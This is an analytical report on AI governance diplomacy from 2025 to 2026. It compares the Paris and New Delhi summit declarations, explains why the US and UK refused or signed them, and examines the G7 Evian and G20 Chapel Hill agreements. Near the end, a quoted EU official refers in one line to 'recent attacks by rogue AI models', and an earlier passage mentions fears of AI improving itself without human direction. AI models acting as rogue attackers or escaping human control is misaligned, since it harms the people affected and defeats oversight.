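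Finally, these governments wanted a say in international AI governance. Okolo and Raji point out that most of them had no part in writing the AI principles of the OECD or of the Global Partnership on AI, an expert body that France and Canada helped found. Most had also been absent from Bletchley and from the leaders' session in Seoul, so they had little reason to treat those meetings' focus on frontier models as a settled global priority.

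Some also see safety rules as a barrier to catching up. Testing and paperwork cost a start-up in Nairobi proportionately more than they cost Google. According to Pouget, the French commission suspected that talk of extreme risk was helping to justify such barriers, and warned that countries might accept security rules "as the price of access to the technology" even if the rules concentrated development in a few places. Okolo and Raji cite critics of the EU's influence who say that rules written in Brussels may not suit poorer countries' laws or enforcement budgets. Brookings attributed the summits' shift towards spreading AI partly to this fear of exclusion by "economic and regulatory barriers".

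AI regulation has support in poorer countries too. Members of parliament in Nigeria and Kenya have proposed AI bills, and the Kenyan one includes licensing requirements. The African Union adopted an AI strategy in July 2024 that covers bias, unemployment, electronic waste, pressure on water supplies and the loss of local knowledge. African governments have worried about different harms from those discussed at Bletchley. Rachel Adams of the Global Centre on AI Governance, based in South Africa, told Transformer that mainstream debates on AI safety had not drawn enough on the knowledge and circumstances of developing countries, which is a reason to widen those debates.

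The demand for access explains why the New Delhi declaration has so much about sharing AI, but not why the sharing is voluntary. Countries without chips had good reason to want firm promises of computing power, and the French commission had proposed one in 2024, under which anyone investing in computing power would offer 1% of it to developing countries. According to Nolan, the New Delhi declaration avoided the fact that a handful of countries and companies control the resources needed to build frontier models. The United States and China together have roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. They and their companies had more to lose from a binding promise than the countries it would have benefited.

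### How much influence companies had

AI companies had close access to both hosts. The French commission included the founder of Mistral, senior scientists from Google and Meta, and Cédric O, a former digital minister who had invested in Mistral and worked to loosen the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. The commission's co-chair then organised the summit. But the commission also proposed binding international standards and measures against dominant companies, which a body controlled by the industry would be unlikely to recommend.

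In preparation for the summit, the French organisers involved more than 700 people and organisations in five working groups and consulted 800 companies and civil society groups. These figures give little indication of whose comments had influence. CSIS found that companies which had promised in Seoul to publish plans for managing severe risks did not present them at the summit, and used the stage to show new products.

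In *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, Alanoca and Okolo (2026) criticise what they call corporate capture at the New Delhi summit. They relay a complaint from Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, that the organisers excluded civil society from the main discussions on a day when the heads of large technology companies attended. Nelson made the complaint on a panel scheduled for the last session of the last day, in a distant room.

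These accounts show that companies had access, but none traces a sentence in a declaration to a company. The evidence of company influence is better for the separate promises that companies made. In Seoul, 16 companies promised to set limits on risk and not to develop or release a model if they could not stay within those limits. The New Delhi commitments, signed by 13 companies, cover only testing in neglected languages and publishing information about how people use AI. Before the summit, Abhishek Singh had wanted companies to share usage data with governments, but they agreed to publish anonymous, aggregated findings. That may have been a concession to the companies, but Singh had also cited Anthropic's existing publications as a model, so the promise was perhaps close to what he had asked for.

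The industry was not united behind weaker texts either. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity", and in New Delhi Sam Altman of OpenAI suggested an international body for AI modelled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities. Supporting a new body in a speech requires little of a company, though, and IAPS notes that several signatories of the Seoul commitments had still not published the safety plans they promised.

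### Governments that now ask for more

Some governments are asking for stronger texts, which counts against the idea that most preferred soft ones. Canada has sought more on AI at the G20 this year, and Britain has gone further. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that systems might soon begin to improve themselves without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

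Some of this demand is older. Britain refused to sign in Paris partly because it found the text too weak on national security. In New Delhi, Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI, told Nolan that people had discussed child safety, national security and loss of control in the corridors "with greater urgency than ever", but that these subjects were missing from the official outcome. DGA Group judged in *AI Impact Summit Raises India's Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) that outside pressure appeared to have softened parts of the New Delhi declaration, which would mean India had wanted something stronger.

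Burnham's proposal is weaker evidence about the earlier summits. AI has advanced quickly since then, and Britain, which signed the New Delhi text, may want more in late 2026 than it wanted in February. Burnham also has domestic reasons to prefer an international agreement. He has indicated that it should come before a British AI bill, which a parliamentary committee requested in September, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Compact therefore lets him call for stronger principles internationally while delaying a British law. In the G20 he will need either Washington's agreement or a text that records its dissent.

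## Paris 2025 and New Delhi 2026: one refusal, one signature

Drafts of the Paris and New Delhi declarations have leaked or appeared in EU records, so readers can check whether the wording changed after Washington objected. The Paris text hardly changed. France kept the language that American officials reportedly disliked and published the statement without a US signature. A year later the United States signed the New Delhi declaration, which contained almost none of that language, but the known drafts date from too late in the talks to show who removed it.

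### How the Paris text took shape

The earliest reported draft was far more ambitious than the statement France published. In mid-December, Hersey (2024) reported in *Global AI governance consensus could be established by French summit* that the draft included plans for an international consensus on AI governance and a new global forum to go with it. The OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and the international network of AI safety institutes would have contributed to the forum. In *Paris, where the world left AI safety and regulation concerns behind*, Hersey (2025) quoted an early draft, possibly the same one, in which participants "committed to a clear monitoring of the progress achieved" on the voluntary promises from Bletchley and Seoul.

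In the final statement, participants only "note" those promises. The text no longer mentions the safety institutes or the new forum. Instead, participants reaffirm their commitment to a Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel, both of which UN members had already agreed to create.

Most of this weakening had happened by 30 January 2025, ten days after Trump took office. The draft published in Transformer's *Leaked* bears that date and matches the final statement almost word for word. The Council of the EU's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) records that EU governments authorised the European Commission on 2 December 2024 to negotiate, and discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January. Comparing the first of those drafts with the last would show how much changed after the inauguration.

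Several governments had reasons to want the cuts. The new US administration was unlikely to welcome another global forum. The French hosts wanted China's signature, and China did not belong to the network of safety institutes. *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration* (Hallam, 2025) reports that China did sign, which surprised some observers. The French organisers also had little attachment to the safety agenda. Transformer reported that Anne Bouverot had recently dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction". The Biden administration is the least likely source of the cuts affecting the institutes, because it had helped to set up their network and chaired it.

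The sentence on mapping AI governance is poor evidence that Washington softened the text in the final days. It is weaker in the final statement than in the draft that the Council of the European Union circulated on 7 February, but the weaker wording was already in the 30 January draft. The Commission had revised its version after comments from member states, so the "mapping" may have been a European request that France did not accept. Two versions may also have circulated at the same time.

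### What Washington disliked in it

The US government gave no official reason for refusing to sign, but press reports offered two. According to Politico, as relayed in heise online's *AI summit in Paris*, the obstacle was language calling for "sustainable" and "inclusive" AI. An official from a signatory country, present for the talks, told the *Financial Times* that language about multilateralism had put the Americans off. That report, reproduced in Unique Tokens' *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI*, cited one of the statement's priorities, "reinforcing international co-operation to promote co-ordination in international governance".

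Both explanations fit the declaration's text. "Inclusive" and "sustainable" were in its title and recurred throughout. Both words were politically awkward for the administration, which in its first days had ordered federal agencies to end diversity and inclusion programmes and announced that it would leave the Paris climate agreement. Jeni Tennison of Connected by Data, a British campaign group, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that the refusal was unsurprising because the administration's version of free speech "blacklists these terms".

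The account about multilateralism comes from one unnamed official, but later events support it. The statement endorsed the UN's Global Dialogue, which Michael Kratsios attacked by name in New Delhi the following year.

JD Vance's complaint about "excessive regulation", which many reports gave as the American reason for not signing, fits the statement less well. The statement does not use the word "regulation" or ask any government to pass a law, and Vance was mainly attacking existing EU laws. The word "inclusive" had already appeared several times in the Bletchley Declaration, which the United States signed under Biden.

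France had warning that the US might not sign. Transformer predicted the week before the summit that the emphasis on diversity, inclusivity and sustainability would make an American signature unlikely, and the objections were public by Monday 10 February, according to City AM's *UK and US refuse to sign AI summit agreement*. The disputed words stayed in anyway. France would have given up little of substance by dropping "inclusive" from the title, so the French may have concluded that this would not be enough to get the US to sign, or that a signature was not worth the embarrassment of renaming the statement. After the refusal they played down the text, heise online reported.

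The United States held out, but on the available evidence this did not change the final text. There is also no sign that it tried to keep others from signing. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, Poland and Ukraine all rely heavily on American military support, and all of them endorsed the statement. If US officials privately warned allies against signing, the warnings had little effect, with one possible exception.

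### Why Britain stayed out

Downing Street's reasons were almost the opposite of Washington's. An official said in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) that the statement "did not provide enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions" about national security. Vallance (2025) gave Parliament nearly the same answer two weeks later in *Artificial Intelligence*, as did Twycross (2025) in a letter that July.

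Britain had tried to change the text. Clark, the minister responsible for AI, told Parliament in March that ministers had "worked hard to agree text" balancing opportunity with security but "were not able to reach agreement on all parts" (Clark, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). On the day of the refusal, Clark had spoken only of areas "that we didn't quite agree with" (Figueiredo and Hersey, 2025, *UK just 'didn't agree' with parts of AI summit declaration, minister says*).

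None of these answers identifies a disputed word. In April, Baroness Kramer, a Liberal Democrat peer, asked which words the government had wanted removed. Lord Vallance, the science minister, offered to write to her with "the precise details", according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer* (2025).

The official complaint matches the text. The word "security" does not appear in the Paris statement, and its paragraph on governance lists principles and forums without saying what any of them should do. A footnote limits the statement to civil uses of AI, in line with earlier summits. The statement could still have covered the threats discussed at Bletchley, such as criminals using AI to develop weapons or attack computer networks, but it does not mention them.

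People who wanted stronger international action also found the statement too vague. Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called ambiguous pledges "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration", as Taipei Times (2025) reported. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, another group campaigning on extreme risks, told Transformer that the draft was a "wasted opportunity". Critics of the statement therefore did not necessarily sympathise with Washington. But someone close to the British government gave the *Financial Times* a different reason for Britain's refusal to sign, saying the wording was "too restrictive". That is hard to reconcile with the complaint about vagueness, unless Britain found some passages too vague and others too restrictive.

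Many observers suspected that Britain was following the United States. On Monday 10 February the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told Politico that Britain was still "in negotiations" and called the United States an "unignorable force". On Tuesday Downing Street's spokesperson denied knowing Washington's position or the reasons for it, City AM reported. Newspapers had been discussing the American objections since the previous day, so this answer was almost certainly incomplete. According to heise online, some reports suggested that London saw little point in a declaration without the leading AI power and did not want to oppose the United States.

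The most specific explanation came from a Labour MP quoted in The Guardian's *US and UK refuse to sign Paris summit declaration on ‘inclusive’ AI* (2025). The MP said Britain had "little strategic room but to be downstream of US", and saw a risk that OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic would stop giving the UK AI Safety Institute access to their latest models. The institute depended on the companies' cooperation, so losing access would have been a serious setback. But the MP was describing what the American companies might do, and did not report a threat from them or from Washington.

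Others thought Britain might follow Washington by choice. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the institute, told Transformer before the summit that if the Americans did not sign, Britain "should strongly consider also declining". The University of Oxford's *Expert Comment* attributed the decision partly to strategic alignment with Washington and partly to Britain's existing preference for less precautionary rules than the EU's.

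Downing Street denied the link, insisting that "this isn't about the US". Britain's other decisions in Paris give the denial some support. Britain joined the summit's Coalition for Sustainable AI and backed a statement on cybersecurity. If it had simply been copying American objections, it would probably have avoided an initiative with "sustainable" in its name.

Britain's signature in New Delhi a year later is harder to reconcile with its stated reasons. That declaration does not address global governance and mentions security only briefly, in general terms. A British official could reply that a text cannot be unclear about governance if it makes no claims about it. But if Britain refused in Paris because the statement did too little on these subjects, it is odd that it signed one that did no more. The obvious difference is that the United States, which also refused in Paris, signed in New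 Delhi. Britain and the United States have made the same choice at all four summits, but four cases are few, and the two governments often agree anyway.

Britain's wish to stay close to Washington therefore probably played some part in the decision. None of these accounts describes the United States making a demand or attaching a penalty to signing, so this would have been Britain's own caution about a powerful ally.

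### New Delhi: a finished text waiting for signatures

India had been expected to publish its declaration on Friday 20 February 2026 but did so a day later. That Friday, its technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, explained that India was "just trying to maximize the number" of endorsers, according to an AFP report in Arab News, *Global AI summit in India still without final statement* (2026).

EU records show that this delay did not hide a substantial dispute over wording. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) contains the text as it stood on 10 February, and the Council's *Declaration to be endorsed by the Commission on behalf of the Union* (2026) has the same wording three days later. India then made only language corrections, such as changing "complimentarily" to "complementarity". Any American influence on the substance must therefore date from before 10 February.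 The cover note of that day labels the text "revised", so at least one earlier version existed.

The extra day probably didn't secure the American signature either. Vaishnaw had already said on the Friday that all the major countries had signed, and Business Today's *India AI Impact Summit declaration endorsed by US, 79 other countries* (2026) named the United States and Britain among the endorsers before India released the text.

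That same Friday, Kratsios told the summit that Washington totally rejected global governance of AI, while the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) announced that the endorsement would reaffirm the EU's commitment to "strengthening global AI governance". Both the United States and the EU could sign because the declaration never mentions such governance.

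Washington also got its preferred language in a separate joint statement with India on 20 February, in which the two countries promised a global approach to AI that was "unapologetically friendly to entrepreneurship and innovation", as quoted in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). This may have made it easier for Washington to accept a summit text written mainly for poorer countries. The two documents could also have been part of a trade, but the reports do not connect them.

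### Why the signature counts differ

The New Delhi totals range from 86 to 92, mainly because some governments joined late and reporters treated the two organisations that signed differently. On 21 February the list had 86 countries and two organisations, according to Business Today's *86 countries back India AI Impact Summit declaration* (2026). ThePrint's *AI Summit ends with 88 nations adopting New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted all 88 as countries.

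The list published by the AI Impact Summit (2026) has 89 names, 87 of them countries, including Bangladesh, the first to join late. The total later reached 91, the figure in Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*. Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) reported 89 countries and the EU, which is the total of 91 minus the UN's agricultural fund.

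The Paris list was messier. The Élysée's press release of 11 February has 73 numbered entries, including Estonia twice, the UN, the university Sciences Po and the AI company Hugging Face. Without the duplicate and the organisations, 57 states remain, counting the Vatican. That evening Figueiredo and Hersey reported 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union, which adds up to the 60 signatories many newspapers reported. Computer Weekly's "61 countries" probably includes organisations. The Élysée had said that more governments might sign in the hours after the summit.

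India's softer text brought in governments that rarely agree with one another, but it did not keep everyone who had signed the French one. Russia, Iran, Israel, Saudi Arabia, Cuba and Myanmar appear on the New Delhi list of 87 but not on the Élysée's list for Paris. Nigeria, South Africa and Thailand signed in Paris but are missing from the New Delhi list.

### Which words disappeared

The two declarations are similar in length, so a simple count gives a fair comparison. The figures below cover the main text and section headings, but not the document titles.

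| Word | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, risks | 1 | 0 |
| Safety | 4 | 0 |
| Safe | 2 | 0 |
| Security | 0 | 2 |
| Secure | 2 | 2 |
| Inclusive | 4 | 0 |
| Sustainable | 5 | 0 |
| Governance | 5 | 0 |
| Human rights | 3 | 0 |
| Voluntary | 1 | 10 |

CEPA is correct that the New Delhi declaration never uses "risk" or "safety". The Bletchley declaration used "risk" well over a dozen times, and Singh and colleagues counted 15 references to AI safety in it. They counted six in the Paris statement, which matches its four uses of "safety" and two of "safe". Even six overstates the statement's attention to safety, because one of those uses is in the name of the Bletchley summit.

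The New Delhi signatories came closest to a warning when they said that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". The phrase echoes the Bletchley Declaration's call to deepen understanding, but it replaces "potential risks" with "potential security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important".

Other changes affected the wording more than the substance. The word "inclusive" is gone, but the declaration has a section on access to AI for disadvantaged people and another on making computing resources affordable for "all countries". Governments that wanted a fair share of AI's benefits therefore kept much of the idea. The same is partly true of "sustainable", because the signatories still acknowledged AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources and supported more efficient systems.

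The New Delhi declaration dropped the Paris language on governance without a comparable replacement. In Paris, the signatories named the UN, UNESCO, the OECD, the Council of Europe, the African Union, the G7 and the G20, and supported "coordination in international governance". The New Delhi signatories referred only to "existing international and other initiatives" and promised to work together "while respecting national sovereignty". Of all the changes, this one most clearly matches the American position.

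Eight of the ten uses of "voluntary" describe something the summit produced, such as a charter, a set of principles or a shared collection of tools. The word adds nothing legally, since the whole declaration is non-binding. Its repetition suggests that at least one delegation worried that these projects would later become obligations. India already expected the projects to be voluntary, so it gave up little by repeating the word.

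The signatories of the Paris declaration talked about governance more often, but they promised little beyond continued discussion and support for bodies that the UN was already setting up.

### Who took them out

DGA Group, an international advisory firm, gives the most direct account of how the New Delhi text changed. It suspected outside pressure, and cited as evidence that the text omits "inclusivity", a central theme of Prime Minister Narendra Modi's speech, and that during the negotiations a proposed "AI Safety Commons" became the "Trusted AI Commons", a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practices for testing AI systems. DGA did not say who had applied the pressure or how it knew.

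The draft of 10 February already uses the name "Trusted AI Commons", so the project had been renamed by then. Its described purpose stayed the same, but the new name is more ambiguous and weakened the link with Bletchley.

The names of the summit's working groups support DGA's account. India had called two of them "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Inclusion for Social Empowerment", but the matching sections of the declaration are headed "Secure and Trusted AI" and "Access for Social Empowerment". Because India had chosen the words "safe" and "inclusion" itself, the changes suggest that it was accommodating another government, or expected to have to.

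The United States is the most likely one. The reported obstacles in Paris were the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and support for international governance, and none of these appears in the New Delhi text that Washington signed. In June 2025 the administration also removed "safety" from the name of the American AI Safety Institute.

But other governments could have asked for some of the same changes. Britain had renamed its institute the AI Security Institute three days after the Paris summit, so it too might have preferred "secure" to "safe". The removal of "human rights" would have suited several of the new signatories, including Iran and Myanmar, at least as well as Washington. India wanted a long list of signatories, which gave it a reason to remove anything contentious. It did not oppose AI rules as such, since on 10 February it announced some of the world's strictest rules on deepfakes,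 with removal deadlines as short as three hours, according to DGA.

DGA wrote that the EU endorsed the declaration but reportedly withheld support from certain projects that it thought duplicated existing UN work. DGA did not list the projects, and the Commission's announcement did not mention the reservation. A government can "take note" of a project without joining or funding it, so the EU's reservation may help explain why the signatories only "take note" of so many of the summit's products, including the charter on access to AI and the network of scientific institutions.

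That phrase would have suited both Brussels, which wanted to protect the UN's role, and Washington, which wanted to limit it. Even a complete record of the wording changes would therefore not show whose objection India was meeting. India most likely changed the wording partly to get the American signature. It may have done so at the request of the US or because it remembered what had gone wrong in Paris, but neither would count as pressure unless US officials had attached consequences to refusing.

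## The G7 and G20 in 2026: what Washington asked for and what was agreed

The United States attended the Paris and New Delhi summits as a guest, and reporters learned of its objections mainly from anonymous officials. In 2026 it chaired the G20. A White House official announced the US aim just before the G20's technology ministers met in September, and the ministers published their agreement at the end of the meeting, so the aim and the agreement can be compared. The G7, chaired by France, had already discussed AI in June.

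### Evian: child safety and a lunch about standards

G7 leaders met at Evian from 15 to 17 June and adopted nine declarations, including one on a safer internet for children (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The leaders promised AI systems that are safe by design and suited to the user's age, and joint measures against AI-generated child sexual abuse material. They also agreed to move from separate national regulations on the subject towards a harmonised framework among advanced economies. Any member could have blocked that commitment under the consensus rule. Washington therefore accepted the goal of common rules on at least one subject, four months after Michael Kratsios said in New Delhi that it "totally" rejected global governance of AI.

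The leaders did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's project for getting developers of advanced AI to follow a code of conduct and report on how they do so. Japan started it in 2023, and officials updated the reporting system a month before Evian. No public account shows who wanted it left out. Washington may have objected, but France may also have preferred a project of its own.

On the last day of the G7 summit, the leaders spent more than two hours at lunch with 11 company heads, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Arthur Mensch of Mistral. Afterwards President Emmanuel Macron said the G7 would create a platform for "a couple of democracies to define standards" for frontier models, and that ministers would work on it in September, according to POLITICO's *West plays nice on AI in bid to shut out China*. Leaders were again discussing the most advanced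 systems, which the Paris and New Delhi declarations had largely ignored.

Washington had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's newest models the previous Friday, but Mensch said the lunch had not addressed the cutoff "head-on". The EU also avoided making an issue of it. Ursula von der Leyen said Europe and the United States "should work together on AI". Europeans may have kept quiet because they depend on American models, or because they thought the shock of the cutoff would make Washington more willing to cooperate.

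The Americans gave up little by agreeing to talk about standards. Two weeks earlier, Trump had signed an order that invited developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to some models before release and expressly ruled out any licensing requirement. Mensch worried that the United States would write the standards itself. He told POLITICO that American firms tended to say "Trust us", and that a company could become "unassailable" abroad by "owning the standards and enforcing them".

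### What Washington asked for in Chapel Hill

Technology and trade ministers from the G20 met in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September. The White House official said the United States would press members not to set up new AI regulators. Kratsios, one of the two hosts, asked them to adopt the "Carolina Principles", under which they would "reserve new regulation for novel considerations", according to the Reuters report in Geo News' *US urges hands-off approach to AI regulation at G20 tech meeting* (2026).

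Kratsios argued that governments "should not treat every emerging technology as a first-of-its-kind policy problem". A bank that uses AI to assess loans, for example, is already subject to banking and discrimination law, and the officials who enforce those laws know the sector better than a new AI regulator would. He accepted that some technologies need new rules. His example was commercial drones, because existing aviation rules were not written for large-scale drone delivery, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026).

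Washington's request about new bodies went further than its request about new rules. Stan (2026), in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*, pointed out that Washington was asking governments not to create organisations that could write AI rules, rather than proposing rules it preferred. Stan added that national governments cite agreed G20 language when they act at home.

Canada announced a different aim. A government spokesperson said its delegation would ask countries to balance innovation with "public trust and safety". Canada stated this disagreement in advance even though it was in a trade war with the United States and had reason to avoid another quarrel.

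The American position also suited American companies. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, told reporters in Chapel Hill that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave product safety to companies. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that the administration had become more anxious to keep other countries "within the American tech ecosystem" because Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, had improved.

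### Comparing the request with the result

The ministers agreed on three texts. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* has 24 short clauses on research, commercialisation and adoption. A longer G20 Innovation Ministerial Statement also covers AI in public services, skills, intellectual property, technical standards and supply chains. *The G20 AI Prosperity Objectives* (2026) sets out nine aims for training people to use AI.

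The table compares what US officials asked for, in Chapel Hill or earlier in the year, with the wording of the principles and the statement.

| Subject | US position | Agreed wording | Qualifier or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing rules | Use each sector's current rules | "Apply existing sector-specific regulatory frameworks" | "where appropriate" |
| New rules | "Reserve" them for novel considerations | "Focus any new regulation on novel considerations", and fill gaps without duplicating protections | Regulators keep flexibility where existing frameworks "do not fit neatly" |
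| Cost of delay | Fear of speculative risks holds back adoption | "Consider the opportunity cost of delayed or forgone adoption" | "among other factors" |
| International governance | Reject global governance of AI | Members should make their own policies and "preserve national sovereignty" | Members may still take part in "international discussions" |
| Data | Oppose laws that require local storage | Address "unnecessary data localization mandates" | Respect for privacy, data protection and existing law |
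| New oversight bodies | Do not create them | No explicit wording | |

Washington got something on every line except the last. The clause on delayed adoption is probably its clearest gain, because it calls on regulators to count the benefits people miss while a product waits for approval. The passage on data storage repeats a complaint that Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to make in February.

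The qualifiers reduce these gains. A government that prefers a general AI law to sector-by-sector rules can say that existing frameworks are not "appropriate" for AI. The clause on new rules also uses "focus", a weaker verb than the "reserve" Kratsios used the day before. Reserving regulation for novel problems rules it out elsewhere, but a government can focus on them and still regulate other things. Kratsios may only have been paraphrasing the text, though, which the ministers had presumably almost finished by then.

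The texts also repeat words from earlier declarations. Ministers used "trustworthy" nine times and "human-centric" three times in the statement, and referred to "fundamental freedoms" in all three texts. They did not use "human rights", which usually precedes "fundamental freedoms" in UN documents. Without it, a European minister can still take the phrase to mean civil liberties in general, and an American minister can take it to mean free speech, which Washington says European platform laws restrict.

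Canada got half of what it wanted. The ministers wrote that governments need to "build public trust", but the word "safety" appears only once in the three texts, in a sentence about comparing product test data between countries.

The word "risk", which was absent from the New Delhi declaration, returned. The ministers supported "sector-specific, risk-based approaches" to deploying technology and spoke of "protecting our peoples from risks". The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI by risk, so the first phrase combines a European idea with an American one. On risk, the text negotiated under an American chair is slightly stronger than India's declaration from seven months earlier.

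Nobody has published the drafts, so it is unclear whether the clauses about innovation were American victories or the qualifiers were concessions. Kratsios had said in New Delhi that AI needs public trust, so "trustworthy" may have been in the first American version. Britain has relied mainly on existing regulators to deal with AI since 2023, so it would have had no reason to resist the clause about existing regulators.

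The text left some disagreements unresolved. On copyright, the ministers acknowledged both "prior and express consent" from authors and "applicable limitations and exceptions", which AI companies rely on to train models without that consent. They left the choice between the two to each member's legal system.

### The missing ban on new bodies

Several reports described a stronger agreement than the one the ministers published. *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members*, a Bloomberg report in The Star, said the principles call on governments to "avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI governance". Jiji Press' *G20 Ministers Call for Curbing AI Development Regulations* said ministers had asked countries to refrain from regulations that would hinder innovation.

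Neither instruction is in the principles or the statement. The nearest clause about domestic bodies recommends applying existing frameworks "to leverage domain expertise, enforcement tools, and contextual understanding of risks". Established regulators already have those advantages, so the clause discourages a government from starting again with a new agency. But a government could follow it and still create an AI office to advise those regulators, or to enforce rules that fill a genuine gap.

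The sentence on sovereignty comes closest to addressing international bodies. In it, the ministers "call on members to develop their own policies", which fits the American objection to a global regulator. But its closing words about "international discussions" allow for the UN's dialogue on AI and much of what other bodies already do. Stan reports that in the same week the head of the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, warned G20 finance ministers that AI-driven cyber risk was the most immediate threat to financial stability.

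A government can also quote the sentence to Washington the next time an American official objects to its AI law, because the principle that members should make their own policies and preserve their sovereignty would cover that law too.

The text may differ from the announced aim for a few reasons. US negotiators may have proposed a sentence against new bodies and dropped it when others objected. They may have raised the point only in conversation and accepted softer wording in the text. Or the reporters who described a ban may have been summarising what American officials told them the principles meant. Only the first explanation would show that other governments successfully resisted a specific American demand, and establishing it would require a draft or a negotiator's account.

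### "All our peoples"

The most noticeable phrase in the three texts is "all our peoples", which appears 11 times in the statement, four in the objectives and three in the principles. "Inclusive" appears once, in a passage about developing technical standards in a way that helps small companies take part in international trade.

In September 2025, by contrast, South Africa hosted the G20's research ministers under the theme "Science, Technology and Innovation for Solidarity, Equality and Sustainability" (Zhong and Feng, 2025, *G20 Ministers Meet to Promote Open, Inclusive Innovation*). "Inclusive" was reportedly one of the words that kept the United States from signing in Paris, and two delegates have described American efforts to remove related language from the draft leaders' declaration. American negotiators may therefore have struck out "inclusive", and others may have asked for "all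 our peoples" in return.

This is still a guess, and no negotiator has publicly confirmed such an exchange. The phrase may have been in the American draft from the start and replaced nothing. The ministers also acknowledged the G20's 2019 AI Principles, whose first heading begins with "Inclusive growth". The United States accepted those principles during Trump's first term.

The change alters the meaning somewhat, because "inclusive" draws attention to people who have been left out and "all our peoples" doesn't. But the ministers still mentioned some of them, promising training for people "with less exposure to AI" and encouraging help for developing countries in running their intellectual property systems.

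### Who agreed

At the end of the meeting, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, the other host, said, "we had all 20 countries agree." The G20 has 21 members (19 countries, the EU and the African Union), and one of the countries was almost certainly absent.

Rubio had announced that the United States would not invite South Africa's government to any G20 event during its year as chair, according to Particle.news' *U.S. Bars South African Government From 2026 G20 and Invites Poland*. The State Department's account of the first sherpa meeting in December 2025, reported by Asianet Newsable, lists 17 other member countries, the European Union and the African Union, but not South Africa, and describes Poland as the only full guest for the year. ABC11's *G20 Innovation Ministerial brings global leaders to NC; here's what to know* (2026) reported that "19 countries and two global regions" were expected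 in Chapel Hill. It did not name them, but the count matches the United States, the 17 other members, Poland and the two unions.

Lutnick's figure is therefore correct if he counted the two unions as countries and left South Africa out. Or he may simply have been using the group's name. The ministers were more careful and called themselves "Ministers of the G20 who assembled in Chapel Hill". The British government published the statement as the work of "the G20 ministers who met in North Carolina".

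On 24 September, Channel Africa's *Minister criticises G20 silence over SA’s exclusion from US meetings* reported that South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, was disappointed that other members had not spoken up about its exclusion. Lamola said South Africa would neither gatecrash the meetings nor ask anyone to boycott them.

Consensus in Chapel Hill thus meant agreement among the governments that Washington had invited. South Africa, which had put equality at the centre of its own G20 year, was not invited and could not object when equality was dropped from the text. Rubio had cited policy differences with South Africa, and no report links its exclusion to AI, so the exclusion is not evidence of pressure over the principles. It did show other members that an angry host could exclude them too.

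### Why China and the EU could accept the text

China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that the UN should be the main channel for setting AI standards and called for a global governance system with broad support, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). He also described open-source development as a way to narrow the gap between rich and poor countries. The agreed texts mention neither the UN nor open source.

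But nothing in them stops China from pursuing these aims elsewhere. Its own new AI organisation counts as "international discussions" as much as the UN dialogue does, and Beijing has long defended national sovereignty in controlling technology. The economic language was also familiar to China, which in July had hosted an AI forum of APEC, the group of Pacific economies that includes the United States. The forum's statement (APEC, 2026) praised "market-oriented, innovation-driven" policies, though it also encouraged putting safety first in AI development, which the G20 ministers did not do.

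The ministers even wrote that consumers will decide which AI models suit them "through free market competition". American officials may have had American companies in mind, but the sentence would equally suit a Chinese developer with a cheap, capable open-weight model. Timing may also have mattered, since Xi Jinping was due to visit Trump in Washington a few weeks later, with AI on the agenda.

The EU's position was more awkward, because it already had a general AI law and was enforcing its platform rules against ChatGPT as the ministers met. But it could agree to the text without promising to change the AI Act. The Act is now one of the "existing legal frameworks" that governments should rely on. The ministers also promised repeatedly to act in line with "applicable legal frameworks", and they supported fitting rules to risk, which could describe the Act's own method.

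Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, told Bloomberg afterwards that the EU wanted more innovation, but that governments should also work together to prepare for threats such as the recent attacks by rogue AI models. "It's not easy to agree among so many different countries," she said.

Kratsios said the principles could be applied "within any legal system". This helps to explain the unanimity, but it also limits what Washington won, because a text that fits Chinese censorship rules, the AI Act and American deregulation does little to constrain any of them.

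### Pressure or a chair's advantage?

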